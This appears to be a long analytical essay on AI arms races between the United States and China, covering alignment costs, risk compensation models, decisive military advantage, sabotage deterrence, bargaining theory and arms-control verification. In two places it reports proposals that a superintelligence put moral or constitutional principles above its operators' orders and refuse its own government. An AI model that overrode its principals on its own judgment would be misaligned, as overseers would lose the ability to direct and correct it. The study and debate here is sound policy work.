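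They conclude that the most suitable areas in which rivals could cooperate are shared protocols and ways to verify what others are doing with AI. Both would be useful for a treaty, but neither makes an aligned AI cheaper to build, so sharing the safest research would not lower a rival's alignment tax.

How much a state risks by sharing depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and finds a method that cuts full testing from twelve months to six. If it keeps the method secret, it can finish testing a month before a rival that skips all tests has a system ready. If it shares the method and the rival gains two months of progress from it, the lead shrinks to five months, and a rival that skips all tests would finish a month before the leader.

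Secrecy is therefore better for the leader if only the first AI matters. But with secrecy, the rival's untested AI still arrives a month later and could harm the world unless the leader's AI can prevent that. Sharing makes most sense for methods that add little capability, or when the leader expects the rival to reach AGI soon regardless.

Researchers in different countries can exchange safety work fairly easily. Researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Developers also publish many of their methods. A rival government could therefore find out how to build a safer AI, but it might distrust a method from an enemy or think the problem too minor to act on.

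### Spending the savings on more risk

When a car becomes safer, its driver may go faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit of a safety improvement, or outweigh it. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model that applies the idea to competing AI companies, and the research group Modeling Cooperation made an interactive version of it.

Each company in the model chooses a point on a curve that shows how much safety is possible at each level of performance. A breakthrough in alignment raises the curve, so the same performance becomes safer. But companies now give up less safety for each gain in performance, and each wants to outperform the others, so they all move along the new curve towards higher performance. This competition can cancel the entire safety benefit. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents the result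 as a puzzle, in which everyone learns how to make AI safer at little cost, yet the AI that companies deploy years later is as dangerous as before.

The result changes if companies are already near the highest performance they can achieve. They then have little performance to gain by taking more risk, so better alignment makes their systems safer. For other companies, small improvements in alignment may not reduce the risk until alignment lowers performance so little that they can reach that limit. After that, further improvements make their systems safer. Alignment research may therefore do the most good when companies are reckless, because they are already near their highest performance.

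Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a related question about computing power. Rivals in their model buy it and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 is an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the computing power is, while α and β measure how fast the returns grow with more of it. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make an AI safe as its performance rises.

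For two identical rivals, cheaper computing power lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is 1. Suppose each rival responds to cheaper chips by using four times as much computing power for both purposes. Safety then changes by a factor of 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 2, odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2 to 1, and the chance that neither rival causes a disaster falls from 64% to 44%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1 and the chance rises to 72%. Cheaper computing power therefore improves safety if the safety tax is low enough, even if it is above zero.

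Making safety easier to achieve increases the total risk only if a developer responds by adding more risk than was removed. The simplest example, from *notes on risk compensation*, has only one developer. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done and C the capability the developer chooses. C can also stand for how widely the developer uses the AI. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The developer values a catastrophe at 0, life without the AI at k, and life with it at C + k.

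One more unit of capability raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer does best where these are equal, which gives C = S − k. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if capability had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 12% |

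Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would alone have cut the risk to 22%, but the developer also triples the capability, and the risk rises to 53%. The developer's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so by its own values it has chosen well. People who care more about survival and less about capability than the developer does are worse off.

This happens only if several conditions hold. The developer must be holding back because of the danger and be able to go further. If 1 were the highest capability it could reach, the last column would apply and safety work would do only good. The improvement must also work above the current level of capability. The developer must know about the improvement and have time to respond to it. It must also prefer going without the AI to a catastrophe, because a developer without that preference would not have been cautious enough in the first place to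 become less cautious.

This last condition matters for rivalry between states, because a government that expects to be at an enemy's mercy without AGI may think that outcome as bad as a catastrophe. In that case k is zero, and the government accepts a 63% risk however much safety work others do. If it thinks the outcome is even worse than a catastrophe, with k = −1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 lowers the risk it accepts from 78% to 71%. A frightened government takes greater risks than a calm one, but safety work by others is less likely to make it take even more.

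People disagree about whether developers are holding back much today. The reader who commented on *notes on risk compensation* argues that they are not, so safety work has no restraint to weaken. The author agrees that safety concerns have had little effect on capability so far, but expects this to change as AI's benefits and dangers grow. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 suggests that the change has begun.

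Faster racing still seems to cancel the whole gain from better safety research only in extreme cases. Modeling Cooperation say that safety research would raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is highly unlikely in practice. In Gan's three-company model, faster racing cancelled only about a quarter to a third of the gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. But if the danger grows steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research, firms can still end up in a race where each speeds up because the other does, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

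Safer AI might also leave a country no safer if the state then uses it for more dangerous tasks. If alignment became cheap and reliable, a military might let an AI run its air defences, where one mistake could start a war.

### What a careful developer should do

Suppose one developer has a powerful AI that it has good reason to think is safe, while others are still building dangerous ones. Karnofsky calls this developer's choice the deployment problem and compares it to racing through a minefield. Going too fast risks setting off a mine big enough to endanger everyone, but going too slowly lets less careful racers get ahead. He thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety took only 10% more effort, because so many developers might fail to make that effort.

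He hopes that careful developers can together contain the careless ones, by stopping them from releasing dangerous AI or by limiting the damage it does. They would need to use their own AI quickly once they were confident in it. It could find and repair weaknesses in the world's software before a dangerous AI exploited them. It could also speed up alignment research, produce demonstrations that convince sceptics of the danger, and help governments look for reckless projects.

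Careful developers would also have to decide what to publish. Karnofsky would share safety methods widely but be more selective about evidence of what the latest systems can do, because impressive results might make others race harder. The weights of a powerful model, meaning the numbers that training produces, need the strongest protection, because a careless rival that stole them would have the AI without doing any of the work to understand it.

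A developer's public commitment to caution might slow its rivals. In the model that UChicago News describes, when a firm credibly commits to safety, its competitors slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. In Gan's analysis, companies respond much more weakly to one company's restraint, so a careful developer could not count on its rivals slowing down.

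A government might instead subsidise computing power for the careful developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk by making the race closer. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often lowers safety, while helping one that is far more worried usually raises it.

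Containment therefore requires careful developers to stay ahead, which gives them a reason to race. It also depends on them judging correctly how safe their own systems are, and Karnofsky warns that a developer will find it easy to believe its AI is safer than everyone else's. In a desperate case, he expects that governments might have to stop a dangerous project abroad on limited information, possibly by cyberattack or military force. A government that did this might believe it was preventing a catastrophe, but its rival would have little reason to see it as anything but an attack.

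## The contest for power that cheap safety leaves in place

If researchers removed the alignment tax entirely and both governments knew it, each state in the example could finish a fully tested AGI in eight months, so neither would gain anything by dropping tests. But each would still want to finish first, and it could buy more chips, steal its rival's research or sabotage its rival's data centres without making its own AI less safe.

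The power the winner would have over the loser still drives the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how safety affects this motive. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control of the system. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about survival and thinks these outcomes are equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

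The example leaves out the danger that China attacks to stop the project. The table adds a 15% chance of an attack and counts it as equally bad.

| Chance of losing control | Chance of attack | Danger of going ahead | Danger of holding back | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% | Go ahead |
| 10% | 15% | 23.5% | 20% | Hold back |
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 20% | Go ahead |

Perfect alignment moves the United States from the second row to the third. Fear of losing control had helped restrain it, and without that fear it goes ahead, even though the chance of war is the same. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make holding back safer in every row.

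Alignment also makes winning the race more useful, because a state's leaders could use an obedient AI to conquer other countries and to keep control at home. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army and police force would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings.

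Katzke and Futerman have the same worry about the United States, where the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else. They point out that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and argue that a superintelligence would likewise have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. A superintelligence could be aligned, in the sense of doing what its principals intend, without putting those principles first.

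### Whether AI would give a decisive advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) count a state as having a decisive advantage only if it can keep imposing its will on others indefinitely. A state that dominated its rivals for two years before they caught up would not qualify.

Katzke and Futerman think a country could gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability leapt ahead too fast for other states to match or stop it, and its new weapons undermined nuclear deterrence. They therefore confine their argument to superintelligence. If AGI spread gradually, a country might gain more from using it throughout the economy than from developing it first, and its rivals could probably keep up militarily.

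Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to meet both conditions. Billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

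If each decade brought a century of progress, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of technology, so the comparison fits a lead of that length. American models have led Chinese ones by seven months, which would amount to only about six years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI improves fast enough in that time to go from roughly human-level to far more capable.

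Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites a recent Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk losing even one major city in a war with China, so the defence would have to be much better than that. Its owner would also have to trust it without having seen it face a nuclear attack.

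Many strategists doubt that any country could gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to erode any lead. Patell and Guest also consider it unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

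The evidence for a sudden leap is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But sceptics quoted by Rendall and colleagues expect the military effect to come more slowly, because inventions have to be procured and manufactured before an army can use them. The case for a decisive advantage is therefore weakest when a country leads by a few months and its rival has many nuclear weapons, which is the United States' position now.

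### Winning first

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence first and then offer terms to other countries. He expects a treaty to fail because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. Each government would be tempted to break out and would suspect the others of doing so. With a healthy lead, the democracies could give up some of it to work on safety, then enforce safety norms on everyone else. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with peaceful nuclear technology, under a bargain backed by American power.

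Amodei proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an entente. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI by scaling quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

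Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI, but his call for a slowdown in September 2026 shows that he no longer wants to scale quickly. Anthropic still argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape AI's rules, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei also seems less sure that the winners would use their power well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, which calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough to wield such power. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If he is right, a coalition of democracies might lose its lead while still debating its terms.

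With no alignment tax, the democracies would not need a lead to make time for safety, and the strategy would depend on forcing or persuading China to accept their terms. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States finish building superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would want a safety regime, though the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

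*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a Current Affairs essay, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which measures that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another. It compares his entente to the alliances before the First World War, which turned a local conflict into a general one. The comparison is loose, but the criticism about the security dilemma is fair when applied to the 2024 proposal, because a coalition seeking military superiority would look the same to Beijing whether or not its aims were defensive.

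Events since 2024 give some reason to doubt that governments would carry out such a plan. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected governments to tighten security as AI advanced, but the US government has loosened some export controls and made commercial deals.

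### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to a decisive advantage should expect its rivals to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to seek such an advantage. Patell and Guest describe the aim as preserving a balance of AI capabilities so that no state gains a decisive advantage.

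Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that fear of losing control would stop a race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Their proposal would matter just as much if alignment took no extra money or time.

For the threat to work, the rival has to notice the project in time, dare to attack it and do enough damage to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, sabotage stops the project only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A government that badly wanted a decisive advantage might accept those odds. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and that bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Protective measures could help or hurt the attacker. Katzke and Futerman observe that the strictest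 security against spies would tend to concentrate a project in one place, where a single attack could destroy more of it.

### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals by committing not to threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made destroying them easy. They call this strategy restraint and argue that it serves American interests, because a war started by a frightened rival would do the United States great harm even if it won.

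Such a promise is hard to believe because penalties that restrain the United States today may have little effect once AI has made it far more powerful. Its intentions may also change if new leaders take office or current ones are tempted by power they have never had.

A deposit would prove good faith better than an expensive gesture. Suppose avoiding war is worth 10 to any American government, and an aggressive government would gain another 50 by crushing its rivals later. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a gesture to reassure them, but an aggressive one would spend up to 60, so the rivals would learn nothing about its intentions from the spending. If the United States instead placed assets worth 60 with a third party and lost them only by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would do better to keep the promise.

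The deposit could consist of AI chips in another country. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them. But a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. The United States might also retake the chips by force, though it would have to attack both the host country and its rival at the same time.

Another option is to build AI that refuses to help destroy a country. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. For this to count as a guarantee, the AI would have to refuse even its own government's orders. It would also have to refuse to build a successor that would obey, or to make discoveries that could lead to weapons capable of destroying a country. Patell and Guest think this is beyond current techniques,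 and that rivals would struggle to verify it or to rule out a hidden AI without these limits. The easier it becomes to make an AI obey its owner, the less reassuring its refusals would be, since the owner could retrain it.

They also suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force. Such a law would be hard to draft, because a first strike with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, so it might not have covered such a strike. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

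A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then attack. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it, it puts its chance of being crushed at one in eight. If these measures cut only the chance of an attack, to one in four, they would halve the overall risk to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent a war. They would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it, so restraint has the best chance of working while everyone is still unsure what AI can do.

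### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman test the argument for an American race by accepting its two assumptions: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. From these they derive three dangers.

The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished its project, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race. It could also try to hide its progress, but that would be very hard. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Chinese theft of American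 research would erase the American lead, but preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of a system strong enough to defeat every army. If AI improved fast enough to give a decisive advantage, there would also be little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that a project run quickly and in secret would put immense power in a few hands and could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

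Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do so. But the payoffs they print would make restraint best whatever the rival did, so two of the entries seem to be swapped. With those corrected, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. They take such low thresholds to mean that verification can be far from perfect and still be good enough.

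The threshold is low only because the payoff for holding back alone is 0, barely worse than the payoff of 1 when both sides race. But the paper also assumes that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If the payoff for holding back alone is −50 instead, a state needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back too, which requires far better verification.

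Perfect alignment would remove the danger of losing control of AI but leave the dangers of war and concentrated power. The race could then stop being a trust dilemma for a national leader who expected to win without a war, because that leader might welcome concentrated power even though it threatens the country's citizens. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, so their argument excludes leaders bent on expansion.

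Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, bases his argument even more on the danger of losing control. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the entente a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but he thinks everyone would lose if anyone built AGI now, because developers are closer to building it than to controlling it. He proposes instead that each country allow AI tools that people can control and forbid AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines do. He thinks both the United States and China would adopt such rules out of self-interest, and could then press other countries to do the same.

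In another post, Tegmark describes a camp in AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it considers superintelligence inevitable. If the alignment tax were zero, his main objection to that camp would no longer hold. AGI could then meet his safety standard, and the suicide race would become an arms race that somebody could win.

More of Rendall and colleagues' argument still applies in that case, because two of their three risks do not depend on misalignment. The United States might lose the race it started, or the race might cause a war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might automate its decision to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Secret cyberattacks could also leave a country weaker than it knew, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

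### Where they disagree

| | Is a decisive advantage likely? | Could a rival see it coming? | Would a rival attack first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, with a lead of a year or more | Yes, through spying, unless security improves | Seems to assume not |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Likely enough to plan against | Deterrence depends on it | Likely |
| Katzke and Futerman | Assumed for the argument | Yes | A serious risk |
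| Patell and Guest | Unclear | Hidden AI is hard to rule out | Uncertain |
| Rendall and colleagues | Uncertain | Capability is hard to measure | Doubtful, but possible |

Other countries could probably detect an attempt to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need enormous data centres, whose construction, power use and supply chains could be monitored. The Soviet Union obtained important secrets even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, could make a project easier to hide.

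Outsiders find it harder to judge what the AI can do. According to Lawfare, the United States seemed comfortably ahead before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and the release caused something of a panic. Amodei told ChinaTalk that many of those who reacted had not been following the technology and had missed the steps that led up to R1. So a rival's progress may surprise political leaders even when experts see it coming. Experts would also have much less evidence about a secret military project than about a company that publishes its models.

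Nobody has direct evidence about whether a rival would attack first. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflicts, though players in a game do not risk their own cities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless research programme, especially if its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that governments might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

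A government might also misjudge whose AI it was facing. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, even though a private company had built it. Beijing might therefore see a threat in a commercial project that Washington did not control.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with one winner raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government unwilling to bomb an American data centre might still take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan if it believed it was about to fall permanently behind in AI.

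Success in alignment could make that belief more common. Leaders who doubt that a superintelligence would obey anyone can hope that a rival's project will fail or that the rival will be afraid to finish it. They would lose that hope if they saw convincing proof that the system was safe.

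## Why rival states fail to agree, and what has been agreed

A war over AI, or a race that ended in a loss of control, would do the United States and China great harm, so both should prefer some agreement to either outcome. States have often failed to reach such agreements. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon looked for an explanation that would hold even for sensible leaders who suffer the consequences of the wars they start.

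### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, such as a territory they could divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, so A expects p − cA from fighting and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means that A gets less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

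p − cA and p + cB.

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both states prefer to war. If state A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of the disputed good by fighting, both do better with any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. The range is as wide as the two losses added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If each side would lose 0.4, both would prefer any share for A between 0.2 and 1 to war.

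States can fail to reach a deal within the range because of private information, which is knowledge one side has about its own strength or intentions and has reason to hide or misstate. Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is weak, with p = 0.6, and a 20% chance that A is strong, with p = 0.9. War again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a weak A will accept a share as low as 0.5, but a strong A will accept no less than 0.8.

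If B offers 0.8, it avoids war and keeps 0.2. If it offers 0.5, there is an 80% chance that A is weak and accepts, leaving B with 0.5, and a 20% chance that A is strong and goes to war, leaving B with nothing. B's expected share is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. B therefore does better on average with the lower offer, even though it risks a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

If A is strong, it could say so, but a weak A would say the same to get the better offer. Proof might be more convincing, but providing it can weaken A's position. For example, if A reveals a flaw it has found in its rival's military networks, the rival can repair it.

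Advanced AI could make this problem worse because countries find it hard to judge what a rival's system can do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains opposing views on the remedy. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's remedy also requires openness, but a government that expects its AI to win wars has good reasons to keep it secret.

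A dispute may also be over something the two sides cannot divide. They can split territory or money, but perhaps not a decisive advantage. If A must have everything or nothing, nobody can offer it a share of 0.6. States can often solve this by paying each other or trading one issue for another. They could even draw lots, since a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth 0.6 to A and avoids a war. But the loser would have to accept the result while it was still able to fight.

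That is a commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to a promise it will later have reason to break. It can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

### A state about to fall behind

Suppose the dispute lasts ten periods, with a new prize worth 1 in each. A has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance will drop to 20% from the second period on. The winner of a war gets all the remaining prizes, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 for every period that remains.

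If A fights now, it expects 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5.0.

If A waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in the first period. After that, B would rather fight than give A more than 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 in any period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to A, so A attacks.

The war leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. B expects only 3.0 from the war. If it had promised A a share of 0.6 in every period and kept that promise, A would have received 6 and B 4. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once B is strong.

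The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 20% in steps of five percentage points, reaching 20% in the ninth period. B can then credibly give A 0.65 in the second period, 0.6 in the third and so on down to 0.3. Together with the whole of the first prize, these amounts add up to 5.1. That is slightly more than A would get by fighting, so A no longer has a reason to attack, even though it ends up just as weak as before.

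A state that is behind in AI may see itself in A's position. If China expected the United States to have a decisive advantage within a year, it would have as little reason to trust an American promise to use that advantage gently as A has to trust B's promise. A treaty that only slowed AI development could still help prevent a war by spreading the shift in power over more years, even if the United States ended up ahead.

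### Whether AGI would shift power that far

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would cause a shift of this kind between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. In an age without nuclear weapons, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to stop its weapons programme despite having far more warheads and wealth.

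He compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its military strength.

AGI would change this only if it let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one blow or stop nearly every warhead aimed at it. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the attack depended on 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the whole attack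 would have only a 37% chance of success. The defender could make it harder still with decoys.

A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices across a border, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels underneath missile defences, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

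This is a strong reason to doubt that A's prospects would collapse as they do in the ten-period example, at least on matters that a nuclear power considers vital. But the argument relies on the weaker state having time to adapt, and Fearon accepts that countermeasures could be costly and dangerous. He also thinks AGI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan that uses better targeting to disable American forces early. A commitment problem could therefore still arise over Taiwan.

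Governments also act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state may attack a rival's AI programme because it expects to fall behind, whether or not the expectation is right. He therefore advises the country in front not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. Companies seeking investment have the opposite incentive, and he thinks they have more influence on what people believe about AGI than the US government does.

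Mueller also gives a reason why China might not attack. If it plans to let American companies innovate first and then copy them, destroying their data centres would destroy what it wants to copy. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, such as sabotage, than about a large war, because attackers may think them easy and safe, and a small conflict can grow.

### Inspection that reveals too much

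Arming raises the same puzzle as war. If two states each spend heavily on weapons and end up no stronger relative to each other, both would have done better to agree not to buy them. Yet Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that states have very rarely made such agreements. They think the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough of a state's arming to prove that the state is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger.

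The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the information that confirms compliance with a treaty can also reveal targets and other military capabilities. Suppose country B will sign a missile treaty only if its inspectors can visit at least 60% of country A's bases, because A could otherwise hide too many missiles. A will open no more than 40%, because if B knew about more bases, it could destroy most of A's missiles in a surprise attack. Both would gain from the treaty, but no level of inspection satisfies both.

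In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in what they call a dead zone for arms control, for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection reveals a great deal about both. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or car industry, but one who examined a leading AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might learn both military and commercial secrets.

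For this reason they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put a verifiable digital mark in every military system or run such systems on distinctive hardware. Rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos but kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

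Companies might join such a cartel to avoid being shut out of government contracts and foreign markets. But the proposal would leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they liked. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small or brief advantage and the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. Anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage will think these conditions won't be met.

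Brundage is more hopeful about inspection. Advanced chips are expensive, few companies make them, and each can do a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors might therefore account for most of a country's computing power without learning every detail of how companies use it, though he thinks the methods need much more research. If he is right, an agreement on the most advanced AI could escape the dead zone even if one on every military use of AI could not.

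In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. States that used to rely on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored agreement as insurance, while states that expected each other to cheat may take a calculated risk on one with intensive inspections. So rivals that have refused inspections for years might accept them after one of them changes leaders.

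### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted the strictest of the three treaties described here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

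The draft limits how much calculation a developer may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the ban would cover a new model trained with a third as much. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI within the limits. Coalition members would find existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. They would pressure outsiders through export controls and sanctions and, if these failed, disrupt their projects.

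MIRI's team thinks that halting in one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they estimate that someone else would probably reach the same level in a couple of years.

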